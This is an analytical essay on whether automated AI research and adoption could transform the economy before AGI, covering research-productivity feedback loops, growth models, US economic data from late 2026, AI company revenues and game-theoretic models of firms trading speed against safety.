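To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into a single score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so a threefold gain in efficiency has needed about three times as much research effort. The same gain adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to roughly triple research productivity, which they estimate requires a gain of about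 15% per point.

They then compare this with what Anthropic's staff report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. In a survey published in 2026, Anthropic engineers said using Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI was giving engineers little or no help in early 2025, this is a gain of about 9% per point, well short of 15%, which would have made them about nine times as productive.

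Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, since engineers were judging their own work. It also covers only tasks that people do, but AI research also needs a lot of computing power for experiments. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to only about 2% to 4% per point.

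The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has produced less progress than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher. The result is therefore weak evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration today and provides little evidence about next year.

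AI companies have published other measures of how much of their own research AI has taken over. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also compared AI and human decisions about the next step in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. Both figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the results. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, since an AI can easily write more code than a problem needs.

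Cunningham and colleagues report that recent AI models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. This unevenness could produce a short burst of progress instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing power that process needs, overall efficiency only doubles.

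Running more copies of an AI might not remove the bottleneck created by tasks it can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. Models that ignore this difference imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led much of the early work on OpenAI's GPT models. That is hard to believe. Greater efficiency is like having more students, but removing the bottleneck requires AI that can do more of the tasks.

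Computing power is another possible limit. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work outside final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A thousand new automated researchers would have to share that computing power. There is also evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large models. If so, a company with excellent algorithms and no new chips would soon stop making progress.

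Opinions about the overall outcome differ widely. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives subjective probabilities that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. The software loop has the lowest probability but could probably run fastest, because it doesn't require building a factory first.

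*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in a model of the whole economy. Advances in one field of research make other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. Growth can't be infinite in a real economy, so the result should be read as very fast growth until something outside the model stops it.

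Bottlenecks do not prevent this outcome if tasks are automated fast enough. But the simulation assumes from the start that software research is fully automated, and much of the disagreement is about whether AI can learn the last few research tasks.

Even if AI research accelerates, the economy might change little at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and they think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. An AI that gets rapidly better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, could speed up its own development while remaining mediocre at running a business.

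### Low and high estimates of growth

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving per task. In a Fortune column, *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), he expected AI to have a meaningful effect on about 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within ten years, with an average productivity gain of about 14%. The unrounded figures give a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.06% a year.

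The multiplication is sound for small changes, so the estimate depends on the inputs. If the 14% gain applied to half of all tasks, the result would be 7% over ten years. If AI did the original 4.6% of tasks for free and workers moved to other tasks, the formula from the ten-task example would give about 10%. Anything close to a quadrupling requires both a large share of tasks and a large saving on them. Acemoglu chose his inputs before coding agents were in wide use, and the 14% describes the tools of that time. His calculation also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out most of what faster research might add.

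US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Jones accepts that AI may be the most transformative technology of the modern era and that growth could accelerate, but he argues that the vast majority of weak links would have to be removed first. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) test this idea against American economic history. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to a Princeton summary (2026), automation accounts for around half of past growth, and AI might still produce explosive growth, but with a delay of 75 years.

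Jones and Tonetti's scenarios vary a great deal. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become visible some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), machines improve everywhere at the pace of Moore's law, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. Much of their disagreement is about how soon AI can do the remaining tasks.

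In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2026), Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Suppose each dollar of machinery produces 40 cents of output a year, the economy reinvests half of that, and 5% of machinery wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 15% a year, and output grows with it. Today, a shortage of workers soon limits this process. Automating research alone may not have the same effect, though it would speed up the transformation if production were also automated.

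In a summary of his research, Korinek compares the change to the Industrial Revolution, before which land limited output and since which labour has limited it. He also describes simulations done with Donghyun Suh. In these, output grows by about 20% in twenty years if automation continues as in past decades. If AI can do all work within that time, output grows more than tenfold, or over 12% a year.

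These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because Acemoglu calculates the effect of limited tools over ten years, while Trammell and Korinek calculate the effect of machines that do everything. Growth after full automation would come too late to count as a transformation before AGI, so the cases in between matter most here. For those cases, Jones and Tonetti's results suggest that growth could stay modest for a long time while AI improves quickly.

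### Why the gains may arrive late

Firms also need time to reorganise. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, summarises work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson on the productivity J-curve. A general-purpose technology often requires large investments in new procedures and skills before any measured gains appear, and statistics mostly miss these investments. Measured productivity dips and then rises, in a J shape.

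Imagine a firm with 100 employees that assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. For two years it pays the same wages and sells 10% less, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, although it is building something valuable. In the third year, with the redesign finished, it sells 30% more than it did before the redesign began. An economist who looked only at the second year would think the AI had made the firm less productive. But measured productivity would also fall if the firm were wasting its money, so a dip does not prove that a boom will follow.

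A delay also lowers the growth rate, even if the eventual gain is the same. If the quadrupling takes forty years instead of twenty, growth from automation averages 3.5% a year instead of 7.2%. Many people would then experience the change as a long boom rather than a revolution.

Ramani and Wang think several hurdles could make the delay very long. Housing, energy, transport and health care make up over a third of the US economy, and regulation and complex physical work constrain all four. London Underground train drivers earn nearly twice the national median wage, although technology that could partly or wholly replace them has existed for decades. Much expert knowledge was never written down, so an AI can't learn it by reading. People may also prefer human teachers, carers and artists, in which case even a perfect machine would not fully replace them.

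Later events have weakened some of the technical arguments. Ramani and Wang suggested that OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 for some time might mean it had lost faith in scaling. GPT-5 has since appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues think that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The social and legal arguments have held up better because they do not depend on what models can do. For example, a law that requires a human driver still applies when models improve.

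They also argue that AI would have to clear the same hurdles before it could become an uncontrollable threat. This doesn't follow for every danger. Jones points out that weak links may delay AI's benefits while making its risks arrive sooner, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could do little to help build houses, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

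### When a transformation could come first

The ten-task formula gives a rough idea of how much of the economy's work AI would have to take over for a transformation to precede AGI. If TFP growth rose from 1% to 4% a year for thirty years, productivity would end up about 2.4 times as high as it would otherwise be. With σ at 0.5, this would require automating about 36% of tasks if displaced workers can move freely, and 58% if they can't move. An AI confined to desk work might reach 36%, since such work may account for about half of wages.

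Reaching 30% growth is much harder. To sustain it for ten years through automation alone, AI would have to take over about 73% of tasks in that decade if workers move, and 93% if they don't. That would include a lot of physical work. Under the highest thresholds, a transformation before AGI is therefore unlikely unless capable robots arrive before general intelligence, or many specialised systems together can do what no single one can.

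Timing matters as much as the share of tasks AI can automate. For the transformation to come before AGI, AI's abilities would have to stay uneven long enough for firms to reorganise, workers to retrain and governments to change rules that require a person to do certain tasks. If that takes twenty years and AGI arrives in ten, most of the transformation will come after AGI, even if it began with much weaker systems.

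Automated research could bring an economic transformation sooner if it eased the bottlenecks, for example by finding cheaper ways to build houses or generate power. But if AI mainly speeds up AI research, and each improvement strongly accelerates the next, AGI could arrive before the rest of the economy has changed much. Developers can install a better algorithm in days, while a new factory takes years to build.

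## What the economic data show by late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, its fastest pace in three years. But labour productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to that quarter, the same as its average since 1947. Companies are spending enormous sums on AI, but there is little sign yet that using it has made the country much more productive.

### Output growth and data centres

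The 4.3% is an annualised rate, meaning how much the economy would grow in a year if every quarter matched this one. The economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months. The government had first estimated an annualised rate of 3.4%, and the rate for the second quarter was 2.2% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). These rates vary a lot. In 2025 they ranged from 0.1% in the first quarter to 4% in the second.

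AI accounts for much of the recent rise in business investment. In the third quarter, investment in information processing equipment grew at a 37.4% annual rate and investment in software at 9.6%, while investment in housing shrank, according to first estimates reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) attributes the growth in investment almost entirely to AI. He thinks AI is crowding out other projects, partly by competing for construction workers. Investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025.

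But much of this spending goes to foreign manufacturers. If a company in Ohio imports a server for $10,000, investment and imports both rise by $10,000, and GDP doesn't change, because nobody in the United States produced the server. In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. The rest of the economy therefore accounts for nearly all of the quarter's growth, although that includes the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs American workers.

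AI also affects the rest of the economy through share prices. Consumer spending grew at a 4.2% rate, and Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes most of it to richer households, whose wealth had grown with the stock market. Those households are spending gains based on what investors expect AI to earn. If those expectations are wrong, the spending could disappear before AI has done much work. By late November, AI companies were already leading a fall in share prices.

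Inflation gives a rough way to tell a spending boom from a productivity boom. If AI were letting firms make much more from the same inputs, their costs should be falling. Instead, according to Baker, prices of computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter, after previously falling. Overall consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier. War with Iran and tariffs have also raised prices, and an economy can have both kinds of boom at once. But the increases suggest that demand for chips, electricity and copper has so far affected prices more than any savings from using AI.

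Philip Jefferson, the vice chair of the Federal Reserve, predicts that chip makers will eventually catch up with demand and that AI will raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually" (Asianet Newsable, *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*).

Even the rise in AI spending has a recent precedent in the internet boom of the 1990s. Capital spending on AI has risen by about 1.2% of GDP since early 2020, compared with about 1.5% over the equivalent period of that boom, according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*. The internet changed a great deal, but it did not meet the higher thresholds for a transformation.

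### Productivity

Productivity is a better test than output, because it should rise if firms are benefiting from their use of AI. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an annualised increase of 3.6% for the third quarter, though it was published before the upward revision to GDP. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. It is therefore nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate.

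It is hard to credit AI with the rise in productivity growth, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, about three years after the faster growth began. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a report in the Polish financial daily Parkiet, gives revised growth figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. The latest yearly figure is 2.1%, so productivity growth slowed while AI use was spreading. Many other things affect productivity, and AI may have prevented a larger slowdown, but these figures do not show an acceleration.

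Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover the latest models. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects later because they think it is a general-purpose technology.

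Total factor productivity (TFP) gives even less support for a transformation. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* reports that TFP has grown only modestly while labour productivity has risen. Fortune (2026) describes the two measures as moving in opposite directions, which seems too strong, since TFP has still grown. In the trench-digger analogy, American workers may have more excavators without having learned to dig better with each one.

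An era of fast growth may also have begun without anyone being able to tell yet. The San Francisco Fed's researchers note that economists recognised the productivity surge of the 1990s only when it was well under way. Early estimates are rough. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and later raised it to 2.1%. The revision to third-quarter GDP growth, from 3.4% to 4.3%, raised the estimated level of output by about 0.2%. According to the Canadian bank BMO, most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Revisions of this size could easily hide such a small effect.

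AI's effects should be easier to see in the industries that use it most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) compares output per worker in publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing with that in the economy as a whole. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per worker rose by 13.7% in this sector and by 2.17% overall. It has long grown faster in this sector, by an average of 7.68% a year since 2010, so the latest rise is about 6 percentage points above the sector's average.

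The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. An extra 6 percentage points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to the national figure, which would be a meaningful gain if AI caused all of it. But the sector includes data centres, which produce a lot with very few employees. Building more of them would raise output per worker even if nobody in the sector wrote software any faster.

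### From saved time to output

Use of AI at work is spreading steadily. In the St. Louis Fed's quarterly survey, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from *The Economist*, gives 41% for November 2025, from a tracker by Alex Bick of the St. Louis Fed and colleagues. That figure is probably higher because it includes people who had used AI at work but not in the past week, rather than because use fell over the following months.

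Such surveys count someone who asks a chatbot for one synonym the same as someone who delegates half their job to it. Bick found that only about 13% of working-age adults use generative AI every day. Figures for firms have the same problem, since a company may count as an AI user because of one enthusiastic employee. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Time saved is more informative. *Fed Study Finds GenAI Savings Boost 1.3% U.S. Productivity*, published by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates, reports an estimate by St. Louis Fed researchers that generative AI saves 1.6% of all work hours. For a 40-hour week, that averages about 38 minutes per worker. The researchers calculate that this could have raised labour productivity by as much as 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared, or a little over 0.4% a year if spread over three years.

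That is probably near the upper limit, because saved time becomes output only if people use it to produce something. A lawyer who drafts a contract an hour faster may spend the hour checking the draft, or may go home earlier. Bottleneck tasks also occur within a single piece of work. If the client still takes a week to sign the contract, drafting it faster doesn't change the day the deal closes.

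*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) describes in unusual detail how Andrew Chen, of the Federal Reserve Board, built a loop of AI agents that wrote and tested an economics paper on AI share prices. The agents started from an outline of a page and a half and, after about five rounds, had a mostly complete paper with a formal model, proofs and data. A measure of drafting speed alone would have shown a very large gain.

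Chen did much of the remaining work himself. The agents missed several relevant papers and could not turn a good referee report into a coherent revision without detailed guidance. His outline contained a mistake that made one of the paper's propositions false, and the agents assigned to find errors did not catch it. He generated five drafts, chose the best, kept running the loop until he was satisfied, and corrected some errors by hand. He thinks the prose is still below the standard of top journals.

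This is only one case, and the agents used Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models might need less help. But it illustrates why a large gain on one task can lead to a smaller gain in finished work. If drafting takes 40% of the time needed for a paper and AI reduces that time to zero, a researcher can finish only about 1.7 times as many papers, even with no extra time for checking. If checking the AI's work takes half of the time saved, the factor falls to 1.25.

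### Jobs

A transformation could also appear first in employment, if firms used AI to replace people before they learned to produce more with it. So far there is no sign of this across the economy. Americans quit 3.4 million jobs in September 2026 and employers had 7.5 million openings, while layoffs barely changed. In November, first-time claims for unemployment benefits were at a 57-year low.

Those figures would miss people firms never hired. A company that wants fewer junior programmers can stop recruiting them, which leads to no layoffs or benefit claims. Carollo and colleagues find some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but they describe the overall labour market effect as small and mixed.

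The dispute is about how much of young workers' trouble AI has caused. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home. If managers find it harder to train beginners remotely, they may hire fewer of them even without AI. Higher interest rates could also have reduced hiring at fast-growing technology companies. A fair test would compare young people in jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do. It would also follow older workers in those jobs, who need less training but do many of the same tasks.

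The labour share, the part of output that workers receive as pay and benefits, was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Growiec and colleagues expect it to fall steeply once AI can replace people in all essential tasks. A record low is what one would expect if widespread automation had started, but it is weak evidence because the labour share was already falling long before generative AI.

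Slow growth in hours worked is similarly ambiguous. American businesses outside farming produced 2.3% more over the year with only 0.2% more hours. AI may have reduced the need for workers, but a limited supply of workers could also have held hours down. Baker mentions deportations as one reason for shortages in construction.

### What investors appear to expect

Official statistics describe the past, whereas bond and share prices depend on what investors expect. In a standard economic model, people who expect to be much richer later want to spend some of that wealth now. They save less and borrow more, which raises interest rates. In symbols,

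real interest rate ≈ ρ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone as they get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 6% should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) by about 4 percentage points. If γ is 2, it should raise them by about 8.

The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by only about 1 percentage point over the year to October 2026. According to Baker, the rise is usually attributed to AI spending, because companies that borrow to build data centres compete for funds. He doubts this and suggests that investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep its rates higher for a while. Some of the increase could also be compensation for inflation. Even if the whole increase were real, with γ at 1 it would correspond to about one extra percentage point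 of growth a year, far below most of the thresholds.

Bond yields could be misleading for several reasons. A ten-year yield contains little information about a transformation that investors expect in 2040. People who think AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates, even if they expect the economy as a whole to boom. Fear of extinction raises rates, because people have less reason to save for a future that may not come. A rise in yields could therefore reflect expectations of either abundance or extinction.

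High share prices need not reflect more confidence in AI, because investors may be buying AI shares as insurance against losses that AI could cause them, an explanation Chen offers. In the main example in Chen's paper, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it was. The dividends of AI companies grow to 3.2 times their old level, while those of other companies grow to only 1.2 times.

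AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money, so it will pay extra for them even if it considers the leap unlikely. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost about twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares. Households can't fully insure themselves because founders and early investors hold many of the claims on AI profits and don't sell them to the public.

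The model shows that expensive AI shares are compatible with a small chance of a transformation that leaves most people worse off. It does not show that investors actually think this way. Its numbers are assumptions, ordinary optimism about profits could explain the same prices, and AI agents wrote everything after the preface.

It also shows why share prices are a poor warning of catastrophe. An AI share cannot insure its owner against extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect the dividends. In the model, AI shares become cheaper relative to others as the chance that the leap ends in extinction rises. A fall in AI share prices could therefore mean that investors expect less from AI or that they fear it more.

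### Forecasts of growth

Short-term forecasts do not show a transformation. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an Atlanta Fed model estimate that growth will slow to 2.9% in the fourth quarter of 2026. Bruce Kasman of JPMorgan, quoted in Mint, expects growth in consumer spending to slow to 1.5% as the benefit of tax cuts fades and fuel costs strain household budgets.

Longer-term forecasts differ much more. Private-sector forecasters usually estimate that AI will add 0.1 to 0.3 points a year to labour productivity growth, which would raise it from 2.1% to at most 2.4%. Anthropic estimated 1.8 points in November 2025, then reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026. BMO points out that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic numbers, which makes the reduction notable. Even in its original report, Anthropic expected AI to add only 1.1 points a year to TFP growth.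 If TFP would otherwise grow by 1%, the total would be about 2.1%, below the lowest threshold of 3%.

However, Anthropic's original estimate was a forecast of what would happen if people fully adopted the models that existed at the time, and it left out whatever better models might add. Much of the disagreement between cautious economists and AI companies may come from whether they include those further gains, as with the growth estimates of Acemoglu and of Trammell and Korinek.

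Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, says that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and that growth could then stay substantially above its long-run average (Rugaber 2026, *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Many of his colleagues are more worried about inflation from the data centres. For growth to stay that high, AI would have to overcome the bottlenecks in research.

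### How far from the thresholds

None of the national figures is close to the thresholds for a transformation. If TFP grew 3% a year and capital grew as fast as output, labour productivity would grow about 4.5% a year, more than twice the current rate. The threshold of 30% output growth is about seven times the unusually strong third-quarter rate.

| Measure | Latest figure | Point of comparison | How it could mislead |
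|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 4.3% annualised in one quarter | 30% a year | Includes a spending boom; leaves out most of the value of free services |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.1% over the year | 2.1% average since 1947 | Can rise because workers have more equipment; leaves out investment in reorganising firms |
| TFP growth | Modest | At least 3% to 5% a year | Same omissions; hard to interpret until years later |
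| Workers using AI in a week | 39.2% | 28.2% in late 2024 | Counts light and heavy use equally |
| Benefit claims | 57-year low | No agreed threshold | Leaves out people whom firms never hired |
| Ten-year bond yield | Up about 1 point in a year | Up about 4 points if expected growth rose by 4 (γ = 1) | Inflation, fear and central-bank policy also affect it |

A transformation could be happening without appearing in these statistics for a while. This is the J-curve effect, in which firms may be building new procedures and skills that statisticians do not count as output. But the effect can hide only a limited amount of growth. If true productivity growth were 5.1% and the measured rate 2.1%, uncounted output would have to grow by about 3% of measured output each year, reaching about 16% after five years. Statisticians could easily miss the first year of such a boom, but by the fifth year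 some of the investment should have begun to produce goods and services that they do count.

Changes confined to a few laboratories are much easier to miss. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. A proof might eventually be very valuable, but finding it adds almost nothing to GDP at first. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Output per hour in the wider American economy rose by about 16% over roughly the same period.

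## Competition between AI companies

AI has had little visible effect on national productivity, but it already earns a lot of money for the companies that sell it. The same companies are trying to build AGI, so their revenue from an economic transformation could affect both when AGI arrives and how carefully they build it.

### How revenue pays for the next model

A company that sells a useful AI model can spend the revenue on computing power and use some of that power to train a better model, which attracts more customers. The company doesn't have to wait for the revenue, because investors and suppliers will advance money if they expect large sales.

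Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and then to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing cost 55% of revenue in that half-year, compared with 201% a year earlier. Investors therefore had to pay for at least half of Anthropic's computing in early 2025, but customers now pay enough to cover all of it.

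Expected revenue matters more for the next purchases. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes Anthropic's agreement to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power from SpaceXAI, which develops the competing Grok models. Once all the capacity is available, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month. That is $18.6 billion over six months, more than twice what it spent on all its computing in the first half of 2026.

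The loop can also run in reverse, because AI companies will find it harder to pay for the next round of computing power if investors expect less revenue. Investors had estimated OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion by applying Anthropic's accounting method. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) puts the correct figure for September at about $50 billion, and reports that shares in Nvidia and other AI-related companies fell after the news.

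The most reliable figures available are the annual ones in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. They are the most reliable because US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such filings, but not of half-year or quarterly figures. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts. Its third-quarter revenue comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss comes from press reports summarised in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

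| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, which need an audit |
| Anthropic revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Prospectus; no audit required |
| Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company figure; no audit required |
| Anthropic operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | Company figure; no audit required |
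| OpenAI revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | Press reports of private figures |
| Anthropic computing cost, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Prospectus; no audit required |
| Anthropic computing commitments over about ten years | Up to $807 billion | Tally by The New York Times; some deals are conditional |

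Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 and OpenAI may report $80.

Larger technology companies are spending even more. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Some also need outside money. Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

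### Speed or safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, a firm that spends more on speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but it has less to spend on safety, so its AGI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe harms every firm, including those that lost the race.

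Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes catastrophe more likely. A firm with no rivals only delays its own prize by slowing down, but one of five competing firms would probably lose the prize to a rival, and its extra care does no good if the rival builds AGI first. Each firm therefore puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

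Giving each firm more resources also brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms exceeds a critical market size. Firms in a market below that size expect to gain from achieving AGI. In a larger market, they expect to lose on average but race anyway, because staying out would not protect them from a rival's disaster. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the paper's three authors work, extra resources may improve safety when there are fewer firms, because each firm has room to pursue both AGI and safety. In a more crowded market, extra resources increase the risk.

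The reversal makes sense given how long firms have to wait for AGI. A firm that expects to gain from AGI has a reason to hurry, but if it is rich enough to get AGI quickly anyway, it gains less by hurrying and can take more care. A firm that expects to lose from AGI has a reason to hold back, since it would like to delay AGI. But if its rivals have so much money that AGI will arrive soon regardless, holding back would barely delay it, so the firm may as well try to win.

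A simplified example with invented numbers produces the same reversal. Each firm puts a share y of its resources into speed, and y is also the probability that its AGI causes doom. A safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the other firms, while doom is worth −1 to everyone. When AGI arrives, its expected value to each of n identical firms is therefore (1 − y)/n − y. The firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm that put everything into speed would take an average of ten years to reach AGI with modest resources, or one year with ten times as much.

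| Number of firms | Each firm's expected payoff from AGI, modest resources | Risk of doom if AGI arrives, modest resources | Same risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.14 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | −0.12 | 26.7% | 28.2% |

The critical size in this example is three firms. With two firms, extra money makes AGI safer, but it also shortens the average wait for AGI from 21 years to a little over two. Over the first twenty years, the total probability of doom rises from about 15% to 21%, because AGI is almost certain to arrive in that time instead of having a 61% chance. The extra money reduces the total probability of doom only over a period long enough that AGI would probably have arrived either way.

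An economic transformation could make the industry more or less concentrated, because it would give existing companies more money and also attract new ones. According to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, Anthropic and OpenAI receive 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups. This figure may overstate the industry's concentration because it excludes Google and Meta. Nobody knows the critical size in the real industry.

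Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an illustrative model of three labs in which the takeoff period lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months if they all follow a common rule on research shares. The labs hurry because they are competing for commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the competition for leadership first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule if the probability at full speed is 75%, and 69% of the gap if it is 25%. Competition accounts for less of the gap if the shared danger is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65% in the first case and 44% in the second. Auditing the labs' safety without limiting their speed does not slow the race in this model, because each lab still gains as much by going faster.

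### What companies know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already found that more competitors usually mean more danger, using a simpler model that leaves out time and money. Each team has a random skill between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning and 1 if it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

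If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Greater enmity (e) therefore increases the danger, while a wider range of skill (μ) reduces it, because cutting safety then has less effect on who wins. The table shows the results for e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, 2 teams | Disaster risk, 5 teams |
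|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
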